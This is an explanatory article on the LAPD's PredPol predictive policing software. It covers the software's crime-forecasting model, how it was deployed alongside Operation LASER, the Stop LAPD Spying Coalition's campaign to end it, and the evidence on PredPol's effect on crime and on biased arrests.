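# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's campaign against PredPol and the LAPD's decision to end it

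## What PredPol was and how the LAPD used it

In April 2020 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) stopped using PredPol, software that forecast where property crimes would occur. Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the city's finances in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group formed in 2011 that wants police surveillance abolished, had campaigned against the software. Its coordinator, Hamid Khan, told BuzzFeed News that the coalition's organising had forced the decision.

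PredPol is short for "predictive policing", a loose term for using past crime data to decide where police should go or whom they should watch. PredPol did only place-based forecasting, estimating where and when certain crimes were most likely without naming anyone. Officers saw the forecasts as small red squares on a map of their patrol area, and the department encouraged them to spend spare time inside the squares.

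### Origins

The software came out of university research on why crimes cluster. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and George Mohler, a mathematician at Santa Clara University, developed it with other academics and the LAPD. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) set out the mathematics and reported the first trials. Brantingham and Sean Malinowski of the LAPD were among the co-authors.

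Brantingham and Mohler founded a company to sell the software. In a later statement about its change of name, the company dated the launch to 2012 (Geolitica, 2021). The LAPD had begun a field trial on 7 November 2011 in Foothill, one of its patrol areas in the San Fernando Valley. BuzzFeed News dated the department's contract with the company to 2011, but that is more likely the year of the trial, since the company gave a later date for its launch.

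### The model

Seismologists' standard equations for where earthquakes strike combine a place's long-term risk with the temporary rise in risk nearby after each earthquake. Mohler and colleagues applied these equations to crime. A badly lit car park might attract thieves all year, and a successful theft there might also bring the same thief back the next night. Criminologists call this second pattern the near-repeat effect.

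The method starts with a grid of squares laid over the patrol area. For each square, or box, the software calculates a current crime rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the rate at time t, in expected crimes per day in that box.
- μ is the background rate, the steady part. A box with many crimes over the whole period of the data has a high μ.
- tᵢ is the time of the i-th past crime in the box, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since it happened. The sign Σ means that one such term is added for every past crime.
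- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off directly.
- ω is the speed at which the effect fades. Each crime adds θω to the rate at first, and the exponential function, exp, shrinks that addition day by day.

In an invented example, a box has μ = 0.02 crimes a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, and thefts occurred there 1 day ago and 10 days ago. Each theft's boost began at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The boost from yesterday's theft has faded to 0.03 × exp(−0.1), about 0.027, and the boost from the older one to 0.03 × exp(−1), about 0.011. Adding the background rate gives about 0.058 crimes a day, nearly three times the rate in an identical box with no recent crime. At this value of ω, a boost halves roughly every seven days, so after another 30 days without a theft the rate would fall to about 0.022.

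Even at 0.058 crimes a day, there would be about one crime in the box every 17 days. "High-risk" meant high relative to other boxes in the same patrol area. The software ranked them all by λ and put the top ones on the map, whether or not a crime was likely in any one of them during the next shift.

The researchers estimated μ, θ and ω from the crime records using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The first step takes provisional values and splits the responsibility for each recorded crime between the background and the crimes before it. If a new theft occurred in the invented box today, the split would be 34 per cent to the background, 47 per cent to yesterday's crime and 19 per cent to the older one. The second step recalculates the values from those shares. μ is the number of crimes credited to the background divided by the length of the record, θ is the average share credited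 to earlier crimes, and 1/ω is the average gap between a crime and the one that set it off. The two steps repeat until the values settle. The equation has no term for what police do, although the purpose of the map was to change where they went.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) independently restated the model and drew attention to its inputs. The formula uses only recorded incidents, not demographic data or arrest profiles. It therefore forecasts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime happens.

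### Boxes, missions and dosage

Much of what the public knows about PredPol's daily use in Los Angeles comes from the city's own police oversight. The Police Commission, a five-member civilian board, oversees the LAPD, and the Inspector General investigates on its behalf. In July 2018 the commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California gave presentations. Three weeks later it directed the Inspector General to review PredPol, a separate programme called Operation LASER, and a public-opinion survey tool. The Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, published in March 2019, ended with recommendations to the department.

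By then the software used ten years of LAPD crime records, taking the type of crime, place, date and time from each. In the trials, the researchers had used only the previous 365 days, a length they admitted was a subjective choice. Every day the system produced maps for each of the department's patrol areas, covering two 12-hour periods.

In the field trials, a program on the police records server encrypted new crime reports and sent them to the company's cloud servers once an hour. At 4 a.m. each day, the software re-estimated its parameters and ranked the boxes. Patrol commanders logged in before a shift and printed a report with a map of the boxes and a list of the nearest cross streets, which officers received at roll call. The map showed 20 boxes for each 24 hours in Foothill, and 20 for the day shift and 20 for the night shift in the other two trial areas.

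The Inspector General's review incorrectly gives the size of a box as "a 500 square foot area", which is roughly the size of a two-car garage. The boxes were 500 by 500 feet, or 250,000 square feet, as Geolitica described them. This matches the trials, which used boxes of 150 by 150 metres because the researchers wanted them to be the size of a Foothill city block.

Officers went to the boxes between radio calls and other duties. The department called these assignments missions, and they were meant to deter thieves by making patrol cars visible. PredPol determined only where officers patrolled. During the trials, commanders encouraged officers to "get in the box" and let them choose their own tactics, such as enforcing laws against minor offences or chatting to shopkeepers.

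The LAPD called the time officers spent inside a marked area "dosage" and measured it in three ways. PredPol's software calculated it from the locator device in each patrol car. A dashboard from the data-analysis company Palantir combined locator data with status codes that officers entered. Officers could also record their arrival and departure through the dispatch system, but forgetting to log out inflated the total. By Palantir's figures, officers spent 28,264 hours in PredPol boxes in 2018, or about 77 hours a day across the city. The Inspector General found such large discrepancies between Palantir's figures and PredPol's that it was difficult to judge the effect on crime.

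Each shift was meant to have a new set of boxes, but most boxes stayed in the same place. Mohler and colleagues found that 97 per cent of one day's boxes in the Southwest area reappeared the next day, 75 per cent were still in place after 15 days, and 62 per cent after 30 days. The background rate explains much of this, since a box with a high μ will stay near the top of the ranking with or without a recent crime. At any one time, the boxes covered only 0.38 per cent of Foothill and 1.32 per cent of the much smaller Southwest area.

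### From Foothill to the whole department

The Foothill trial ran until late April 2012. North Hollywood joined at the end of March that year and Southwest in May, and the last of the trials finished in January 2013. On randomly chosen days, officers in these areas patrolled boxes that a crime analyst had placed, so that researchers could compare the two methods. By March 2019 PredPol was available in all 21 of the LAPD's patrol areas, but department officials told the Inspector General that they offered it and Operation LASER as parts of a toolkit, and many areas had adapted the tools to their own needs.

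As PredPol spread, the LAPD used it for fewer types of crime. The Los Angeles trials had covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which together made up 55 per cent of reported crime there. By 2019 the department was using the software only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles, and no longer for break-ins at homes and businesses.

### Operation LASER and Palantir

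Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, was a separate LAPD programme against gun and gang violence. The department designed it with a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, and paid for it mainly with two federal grants worth about $900,000. It began in the Newton area in September 2011, two months before the PredPol trial in Foothill, and had reached 16 of the department's 21 areas by the time of the Inspector General's review.

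LASER had two parts. Under the Chronic Offender Program, analysts in each area scored individuals and listed the 12 with the most points. Under the original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record. They got one more point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which LAPD staff explained as a recorded interview involving a gun. For the second part, LASER zones, analysts looked at maps of gun-related crime, drew a zone around the densest clusters and submitted it to the area's commanding officer for approval.

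| | PredPol | LASER zones | Chronic Offender Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Boxes of 500 by 500 feet | Larger hot spots, mainly commercial | Named individuals |
| Crimes | Vehicle theft and theft from vehicles (by 2019) | Gun-related and other violent crime | Gun-related and other violent crime |
| Selection | Algorithm | Crime analysts, with a commander's approval | Analysts, with a points score |
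| Duration | 12 hours | At least nine months | Until custody or other removal |
| End in the LAPD | April 2020 | April 2019 | Suspended August 2018 |

PredPol and LASER were easy to confuse because both started in 2011, both sent patrols to hot spots, and the LAPD used the word "dosage" for both. In April 2019, Courthouse News wrote of officers who tracked and interviewed chronic offenders "under Predpol and Operation Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration", although PredPol held no information about individuals. Conversely, the summary above Government Technology's *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program* attributed LASER's forecasts to algorithms. The article below it was a reprint of the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), whose reporter had written that "analysts, not computers" found the places.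 Complaints about secret lists and points for gang membership apply to LASER and not to PredPol, which should be judged on the map boxes it selected for patrol.

Palantir's platform combined several police databases, and analysts used it to vet people for the Chronic Offender Program and to produce bulletins about them. For PredPol, the company supplied a dashboard on which staff could compare dosage with crime figures. Palantir did not create PredPol or calculate where the boxes went.

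### Geolitica and the end of the company

PredPol the company stayed in business for more than three years after its work in Los Angeles ended. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed millions of PredPol forecasts obtained by The Markup and counted 38 American law enforcement agencies that had received them between February 2018 and January 2021, excluding short trials.

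On 4 March 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica, a blend of "geographical" and "analytics". It said that "predictive policing" had come to include facial recognition and forecasts about individuals, and that it wanted to distance itself from these. It also said that its business had changed. Police departments had asked for more control over patrols, so the company had let them draw their own boxes, and some customers had then turned off the forecasts entirely. They were using the product to send instructions to officers and track their cars, which the company now called "patrol operations management". The company did not mention the criticism associated with its old name.

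SoundThinking, the firm behind the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, said that Geolitica would cease operations at the end of 2023. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, PredPol's main rival, in 2018, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. On an investor call scheduled for 8 August (SoundThinking 2023), its chief executive, Ralph Clark, said that the company was negotiating to acquire parts of Geolitica, including its patents and customers, and would move those customers to a SoundThinking product. "We have already hired their engineering team," Clark added, in remarks that WIRED reported and Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* reproduced.

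The PredPol name is no longer used, but software for directing police patrols is still on the market. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2023, its annual report to American regulators, lists ResourceRouter, formerly ShotSpotter Connect, as a product for directing patrols and presents it as an answer to "gut-based patrolling".

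## The coalition's case against PredPol and how it campaigned

Activists founded the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition to oppose a different kind of surveillance, suspicious activity reporting. This national scheme lets local police open secret intelligence files on people for behaviour as ordinary as taking photographs in public. The coalition recounts this history in *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*.

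Hamid Khan, one of the coalition's founders, is an immigrant from Pakistan who had organised taxi workers and started the South Asian Network, an immigrant-rights group, in 1990. According to the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), members spent six to eight months talking to homeless people, day labourers and undocumented immigrants before the coalition went public. They concluded that invasion of privacy was too narrow a complaint, and that police gather information "with the intent to cause harm". The group works from Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles. Khan and another organiser, Jamie Garcia, usually spoke for the group on predictive policing.

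### The argument

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition made its fullest case against PredPol in *Predictive Policing* (2016), an open letter responding to Upturn, a Washington advocacy group that had surveyed the technology and recommended reforms.

The coalition wrote that police stop, search and arrest Black and Latino people far more than others, so these groups appear more often in crime records, and software that uses the records will reproduce the pattern. In 2018 it supported this with LAPD figures for July 2012 to June 2014, which the Courthouse News article *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods* summarised. Of the 484,000 pedestrians whom officers stopped and questioned, 33 per cent were Black, 46 per cent Latino and 17 per cent white. Black people accounted for 28 per cent of the 387,000 arrests, Latino people for 44 per cent and white people for 18 per cent.

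PredPol used only reports of crimes such as car theft, which police mostly learn about from the owners. It didn't use stops or arrests, so the stop figures are indirect evidence at best. To apply the argument to PredPol, the coalition needed to show that crime reports were skewed too. Architecture of Surveillance's web page *Predpol* gives one reason to distrust the data: it came from police reports and calls for service, either of which can contain unsubstantiated allegations. Such allegations would make the data less accurate, but not necessarily biased against any group.

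The coalition also argued that forecasts send officers back to places they already police heavily, where they find more to record, creating "a feedback loop of injustice for already over policed communities". This claim concerns PredPol directly, since the software's only purpose was to direct patrols. In 2018, the coalition added a legal concern that predictive policing makes it easier for officers to justify stopping and searching people.

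Better data would not have satisfied the coalition. It wrote that "the issue at hand is not the data itself" but the racism built into law enforcement. Upturn had suggested that police could use public health information and surveys of crime victims to see problems that crime reports miss. The coalition opposed this because it would give police more personal information, including things survivors of crime had chosen not to tell them.

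The coalition also objected to the criminology behind PredPol, including routine activities theory, which explains crime by the everyday movements that bring offenders and victims together, and rational choice theory, in which offenders weigh risk against reward. It argued that both theories leave out why crime is related to class and race. Garcia made the same point in October 2018 in the journalist Robert Scheer's interview *The Disastrous ‘War on Terror’ Has Come Home*, saying that these programmes treat a person or a place as the problem, "not poverty, not racism, not lack of schools". This is an objection to policing as a response to crime, so it would apply equally to a patrol route that a sergeant drew by hand.

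The coalition distrusted the science partly because the professors who produced it had founded the company. In a letter to the Police Commission, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) complained that the LAPD was crediting PredPol with a 7.4 per cent drop in crime based on a study with seven authors, five of whom held stock in the company. The coalition wrongly called the study a report "published by Predpol Inc." It was the field-trial article by Mohler and colleagues, which appeared in a peer-reviewed statistics journal with a note naming both founders as directors of PredPol. The conflict of interest was real and is a good reason to want an independent trial, but it does not show that the result was false.

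The coalition also charged that PredPol grew out of military programmes for tracking insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Garcia told Scheer about a slide in which Brantingham had placed a picture of Afghan men beside one of Latino youths. The military origin matters a great deal to a group that regards policing as a form of occupation, but it is not evidence of where PredPol placed its prediction boxes on the map.

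Some of the campaign's gravest evidence is about Operation LASER rather than PredPol, although the coalition usually attacked the two programmes together. The coalition wrote in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, an essay for the LPE Project's law and political economy blog, that nearly half of the people LASER targeted were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. It also wrote that police killed six men and boys in or around LASER zones in six months of 2016. Garcia described evictions from "anchor points", homes that police singled out inside LASER zones. Courthouse News later called anchor points hot spots that PredPol had identified, which does not fit Garcia's account.

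### Abolition or oversight

The coalition concluded that the city should dismantle predictive policing rather than try to improve it. Its 2016 letter ended with five demands: a ban on new surveillance technology, an end to existing programmes, full disclosure of their use, reparations for people whose rights police had violated, and the transfer of surveillance money to housing, health, education and jobs.

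Many civil rights groups instead wanted oversight of predictive policing. In August 2016, 17 organisations signed a joint statement to accompany Upturn's report, according to Open MIC, one of the signatories. In the text that the ACLU published, they asked for public audits of every predictive system and continuous monitoring of its effects by race and neighbourhood. The coalition argued that such steps "only legitimize rather than resist" the spread of surveillance, because a tool that has passed an audit is harder to oppose.

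Garcia distrusted oversight because of an earlier defeat. The coalition had collected 3,000 signatures against police drones and kept them grounded for three years. By Garcia's account, 99 per cent of the people the LAPD then surveyed opposed the drones, but the Police Commission and City Council approved them anyway. An ordinance giving "community control over surveillance" would leave the final decision with the same officials.

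In the LPE Project essay, the coalition extended this argument to particular reformers. One was Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, a nonprofit that promotes laws on surveillance technology. In emails the coalition obtained, Hofer privately told the LAPD that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the kind of law he was recommending. The coalition also criticised the Policing Project at New York University, which had run a public consultation on the LAPD's body cameras and took money from Axon, a body camera company that the LAPD later paid $36 million.

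These examples count against the expectation that approval laws will block new technology. They are a weaker objection to reformers who want disclosure and limits on use and accept that police will keep many of their tools. Khan saw no value in that compromise. "Reform is one of our biggest enemies," he told Ugarte, arguing that it lets police rebrand violence as accountability.

### From the lawsuit to the Inspector General's review

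In May 2017, coalition members and Skid Row residents wrote a public records request about LASER, which they knew of from one or two articles. Garcia told Scheer that the LAPD sent a couple of emails asking for time and then stopped responding. The coalition sued in February 2018, and the department handed over documents within two weeks.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had sued for records on LASER, so the lawsuit revealed little about PredPol. The records it obtained included an October 2017 checklist on how officers should deal with "chronic offenders". The LAPD still refused to release the bulletins that named them.

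On 8 May 2018 the coalition published its report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on the new documents, focus groups and a survey. Community Resource Hub's 2018 web page introducing the report makes clear that the coalition was not seeking more "transparency" or "oversight". The Intercept reported that the survey had 300 respondents from across the city's areas, races, age groups and genders. Of these, 76 per cent said police never stopped them, while 2 per cent said police stopped them 11 to 30 times a week or more.

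Two per cent of 300 is six people, too few for a reliable estimate of how many residents live with stops that frequent. The answers also covered police stops in general, so they cannot isolate the effect of PredPol. Residents in the focus groups described what heavy policing felt like. One said being asked how often police came by was like being asked "how many times do I see a bird in the day".

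The report helped put the subject on the Police Commission's agenda. At the special hearing in July, coalition members held signs reading "Crime Data is Racist", according to *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018), a post by Resist, a foundation that funds the coalition. In August the commissioners voted unanimously for the Inspector General's review. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* attributed the order to a request from the coalition, and Courthouse News wrote that it came "after months of pressure". The review is the clearest example of the campaign obtaining something that directly concerned PredPol.

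Although Khan dismissed anything short of dismantling the programmes as "smoke and mirrors" at the commission, the coalition's own petition, *The LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol & Operation LASER Immediately!*, called for a thorough audit by the Inspector General "to expose the human rights violations of our communities". The two positions are compatible if the purpose of an audit is to gather evidence for closing a programme. The coalition objected to audits that set the terms on which a programme continues.

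In the review, published in March 2019, the Inspector General could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime. Garcia complained to MuckRock that the review mentioned neither the community's request nor the harm to people the police had targeted. The coalition told the LAPD to "stop legitimizing" the programmes by trying to reform them.

### The academics' letters

On 2 April 2019, 68 students and faculty members at UCLA, Brantingham's own university, wrote to the Police Commission. The Daily Bruin (2019), UCLA's student newspaper, reported that they called the research unethical and said it made policies that fall hardest on Black and Latino communities seem natural. Graduate students read from the letter at a commission meeting that month, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. They argued that Brantingham could not be objective because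 he had co-created PredPol and then evaluated it as an academic while the LAPD was paying him.

Chief Moore gave up LASER that month but refused to give up PredPol, saying that losing it would "disadvantage" officers. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department could not "push the pause button" while it rewrote its rules, and compared Moore's approach to repairing a car while driving it. The commissioners ordered the LAPD to report back, and the department kept using PredPol.

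Brantingham seems to have left the public reply to Andrea Bertozzi, a UCLA mathematician who had worked with him for more than 15 years. The following month, she wrote in the Daily Bruin that there was "no merit to the accusations" (Bertozzi, 2019, *Public perception of predictive policing is wrong, it can help reduce crime*). She pointed to more than 15 peer-reviewed publications and to the 2015 field-trial study, and invited those "signing letters denouncing Brantingham" to come and ask about the methods. Her letter was a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it did little to answer the complaint about conflicts of interest, because she was another investor in PredPol, as she disclosed, and an author of the 2015 study.

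By October, the protest had spread well beyond UCLA. About 450 academics, including students, signed a letter calling for an end to PredPol and questioning the "ethics and merits" of Brantingham's research.

### The donation and the October vote

In August 2019 the Los Angeles Times reported that a nonprofit run by one of the five police commissioners, Sandra Figueroa-Villa, had accepted $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company was hoping to expand within the LAPD. She had not disclosed the donation at earlier meetings. Figueroa-Villa said she took the money at the request of Mayor Eric Garcetti. The coalition called the money a "bribe in the guise of 'donation'".

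The coalition identified no decision made in return for the money, which a bribe would require. The failure to disclose was still serious, because the commission oversaw the department that was PredPol's customer. Figueroa-Villa recused herself before the commission discussed the data programmes on 15 October 2019, according to the paper's article, which Government Technology reprinted as *LAPD Changing Data-Driven Program for Crime Prediction*.

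At that meeting the commissioners approved the LAPD's plan to keep PredPol under new rules. The department would create a unit to oversee data-driven policing, consult community groups before starting new programmes, publish periodic reports and write a manual. Officers would stop logging on to computers to record their time in the boxes. Moore rejected the charge that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and he and an assistant chief repeatedly pointed out that it forecast only the locations of property crimes.

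This was a defeat for the coalition, and it closely matched the coalition's theory of reform. The coalition had pressed for a review, the review had found fault, and the commission had responded by approving better administration of the same software. A week later the coalition wrote to demand that the commissioners annul the vote and hold a new public hearing. It accused them of ignoring the academics and the donation, and of "violently removing" members of the public during the comment period. The LAPD kept using PredPol that winter and continued preparing its manual.

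On 9 March 2020, the coalition again demanded that the police commission dismantle PredPol and hold public hearings (Khan 2020, *Letter to LA Police Commission Re Predpol*). Alongside the charge of racism, Khan now argued that the software did not work, citing the Inspector General's difficulty in auditing it and the police departments elsewhere that had dropped it. He also quoted Jamie McBride of the Los Angeles police union, who had said on television that "even the stupidest criminal would notice and go elsewhere". McBride was an unusual ally for an abolitionist group, but commissioners who had dismissed the argument about racism might listen to a police officer who thought the tool was useless. The LAPD stopped using PredPol the following month.

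### UCLA and the federal grant

The pressure on UCLA continued after the LAPD stopped using PredPol. In June 2020 more than 200 faculty members signed a letter urging the university to divest from the LAPD (Xiang, 2020, *Faculty collective pushes for university police divestment, criticizes UCLA’s plan forward*). In 2021 the coalition sued the LAPD for the department's emails with Brantingham. The department had found more than 1,690 records but refused to release any, saying that a review would take too long. When it announced the suit, the coalition also said that the UCLA Foundation had bought a stake in PredPol (Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, 2021, *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor*).

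That September, Moore told the Police Commission that UCLA "was unable to enter into contract with the LAPD" on a federal grant, in a memo included in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Transmittal Requesting Approval of Contract Modification* (2021). The original budget had set aside $150,000 for UCLA to help with a machine-learning analysis of "murder books", the files that detectives keep on homicides. The LAPD proposed to give the money to Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped design LASER and would do the work with Indiana University.

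Moore did not explain what had prevented the contract or mention the campaign. The protests at UCLA could plausibly have contributed, but the only evidence is the timing, and the negotiations could just as easily have failed over legal terms or staffing. The grant was for research on homicides and was unrelated to PredPol.

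## The case for PredPol, and the evidence on crime and bias

Chief Moore and the company defended PredPol mainly by citing the information it excluded. It did not name individuals, and the company said that excluding race as well "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other kinds of predictive policing.

PredPol's choice of crimes was a stronger defence. Police mostly find drug offences by looking for them, so records of drug arrests partly show where officers have been. The owner of a stolen car, by contrast, is usually the first to notice the theft. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, told The Markup that PredPol used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves" and that the company advised departments not to forecast drug offences. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argued in their 2018 paper *Does Predictive Policing Lead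 to Biased Arrests?* that if victims' reports did create a feedback loop, it would lead officers back to places where residents were calling for help.

The company also argued that officers have limited patrol time and must spend it somewhere. Without PredPol, they would choose where to patrol from an analyst's map or by habit, which might be less accurate and no less biased. MacDonald said the forecasts protected "the neighborhoods most at risk of victimization". On this view, moving patrols elsewhere to even out their racial impact would leave the people who suffer most of the thefts with less protection. The argument holds only if PredPol's boxes were better than the alternatives and patrolling them prevented crime.

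### The field trial: accuracy

The best evidence on both assumptions in Los Angeles is the field trial by Mohler and colleagues. Every day in each of the three trial areas, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately placed the same number of boxes. A random number generator then picked which of the two maps officers would use for the next 24 hours. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither the officers nor commanders knew which kind they had. After discarding days when an analyst was absent, the researchers had 249 days with the algorithm's boxes and 261 with the analysts'.

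| | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analysts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest, on days when officers did not receive that map | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |
| All three areas, on days when officers did receive it | 81 of 1,938 (4.2%) | 44 of 2,015 (2.2%) |

The Southwest comparison is the cleaner test of accuracy, since patrols might prevent the crimes a forecast correctly predicted. Boxes placed at random there would have contained 1.0 per cent of crimes. In both rows the algorithm predicted about twice as many crimes as the analysts did, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

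The analysts were a weak benchmark, however. They spent up to two hours a day on the task and mostly put boxes where crimes had just happened. The researchers compared the analysts' boxes with a simple count of the past week's crimes in each square and found no significant difference. In Southwest, the simple count would have done slightly better than the analyst, catching 2.9 per cent. The researchers did not make the same comparison using a full year of crimes, although they cited earlier studies in which statistical models had outperformed ordinary hot-spot maps. Most of PredPol's boxes stayed in the same place for weeks, so a plain map of the year's thefts might have matched much of its advantage over the analysts.

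### The field trial: the 7.4 per cent

The trial's best-known result is a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime. It is easy to read this as the difference between algorithm days and analyst days, but the researchers calculated it another way. They fitted a straight line to the daily figures:

crimes in the area = a + b × minutes officers spent in the boxes

Here a is the expected number of crimes on a day when nobody patrols the boxes, and b is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol. On algorithm days b was −0.000978, or about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. At average patrol levels this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each area, a 7.4 per cent reduction from the 58.17 expected without patrols. The p-value was 0.022, meaning that if patrol time and crime were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would appear in about 2 of every 100 trials. On analyst days b was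 −0.000466, a 3.5 per cent reduction, with a p-value of 0.36.

The two results do not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts, even though one was statistically significant and the other was not. The gap between the two slopes is about 0.0005, and its standard error, calculated from the published figures, is nearly 0.0007, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had produced the larger drop.

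A deeper problem with the slope between patrol time and crime is that the researchers randomised who drew the map but not how long officers spent in the boxes, which depended on how busy the officers were. On days with few crimes, officers get fewer radio calls and have more time to patrol the boxes, so crime could appear to fall as patrol time rises even if the patrols deterred nobody.

The size of the effect is also surprising. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained only 4.7 per cent of crimes when officers did not have the map. Preventing all of them would have cut the area's crime by only that much, so a 7.4 per cent reduction would require patrols to deter crime outside the boxes too. The researchers thought this plausible, because an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for hours. Earlier experiments with hot-spot policing had found benefits spreading to nearby streets,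 but they did not measure any such spread in this trial.

Comparing crime counts on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days gives little evidence about which worked better. In Foothill, police recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the algorithm's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. Even if the algorithm had a 4-point advantage, it would have prevented only about 14 more crimes in Foothill, and two totals of this size often differ by 25 or more by chance.

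CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The blind comparison of maps was very rigorous, but "Effective" overstates the crime result. None of the trial's authors was disinterested. Five held stock in PredPol, and the other two were police employees, one from the LAPD and one from Kent Police in England, which took part in a separate test of accuracy.

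### What the Inspector General could measure

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General looked at what happened once the LAPD was using PredPol routinely. By Palantir's figures, the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes rose by 41 per cent in 2018, from 19,978 hours in 2017. Vehicle-related crime fell by 3 per cent.

The figures don't show whether PredPol caused the fall in crime, or whether that fall was too small to justify 8,000 extra hours, because there was no comparison group and crime changes from year to year for many reasons.

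The recorded hours were also unreliable. For the Devonshire area in 2018, Palantir's dashboard showed 3,877 hours and PredPol's own system showed 901. For Harbor, Palantir showed 9 hours and PredPol showed 373. The Inspector General thought the likely cause was officers forgetting to log in or out of boxes on the system that fed Palantir, and made no further comparisons by area or quarter.

PredPol's system also had faults. In January 2019 it logged 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74 per cent of the visits lasted less than a minute and more than half lasted under 30 seconds, so many were probably cars driving past. The two boxes with the most officer time both contained police buildings. The system recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but activity logs showed the officers working elsewhere for at least part of that time.

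These numbers do not show that PredPol had no effect. To measure its effect, the LAPD would have needed to know how long officers really spent in the boxes and how much crime there would have been without it, and it knew neither. Any effect was probably small. By either system's totals, officers spent an average of two to four hours a day in the boxes of each patrol area, compared with about ten on algorithm days in the trial. If the trial was right about how much crime falls as patrol time rises, that much patrol would have reduced crime by 1 to 3 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes even with perfect records.

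The review also found that after more than seven years of use, the LAPD could not show that PredPol worked, and that its managers had been relying on inconsistent figures. The Inspector General recommended that the department look for independent evaluations.

### Evidence on crime from other cities

PredPol's forecasts did badly in a later test in Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with reported crimes and found that fewer than 100 were right, a success rate below half a per cent. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the analysis excluded boxes that police visited, because when officers visit a box and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented a crime.

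The Plainfield figure is weaker evidence against PredPol than it seems, because it doesn't show whether another way of choosing blocks would have predicted more crimes. Thefts are rare in any one city block on any one shift, so even a useful method will miss most of the time. In the Southwest test, which PredPol's supporters count as a success, the algorithm placed about 4,700 boxes and correctly predicted 46 crimes, so roughly 1 box in 100 was right.

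Better evidence that patrolling the boxes can prevent crime comes from an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses a change to the jurisdiction's PredPol settings in November 2019. The police added burglary to the crimes used to generate the daytime boxes, so officers received new boxes while the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they never saw. Sending officers to the boxes prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved to nearby areas. The forecasts there included assaults, robberies and reports of gunfire, so the figure does not apply directly to the LAPD's forecasts of car crime.

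Ratcliffe (2020) reported that marked cars reduced property crime in a Philadelphia predictive policing trial, but that the small map squares made effects hard to detect. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that evaluations of tools such as PredPol had found no evidence that the tools prevented crime, but the two evaluations they cited, from 2014 and 2016, tested other tools. At their British workshop of police, academics and community representatives, all three groups that rated hot-spot forecasting called it a medium risk, fit for use only in specific settings and with rigorous checks.

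### The arrest study

The dispute over bias is partly about what the word means. It could mean that police patrolled Black and Latino neighbourhoods more heavily than white ones, or that PredPol's boxes led them to patrol those neighbourhoods more than the amount of theft there justified. Evidence that patrols were heavier there is not enough to prove that they were heavier than the theft justified.

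Brantingham and colleagues went back to the field trial to test the narrower question of whether Black and Latino people made up a larger share of arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's map. They found no significant difference, either across whole patrol areas (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

Total arrests across each area also stayed about the same, but arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were roughly double those inside the analysts'. In Southwest, officers arrested 158 Black people in the algorithm's boxes and 71 in the analyst's, and six white people in each. The software seems to have moved arrests to different blocks without adding to the total. The researchers attributed the extra arrests inside the boxes to the higher number of crimes there. Arrests per crime were similar on algorithm and analyst days in North Hollywood and Southwest, but lower on algorithm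 days in Foothill, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9.

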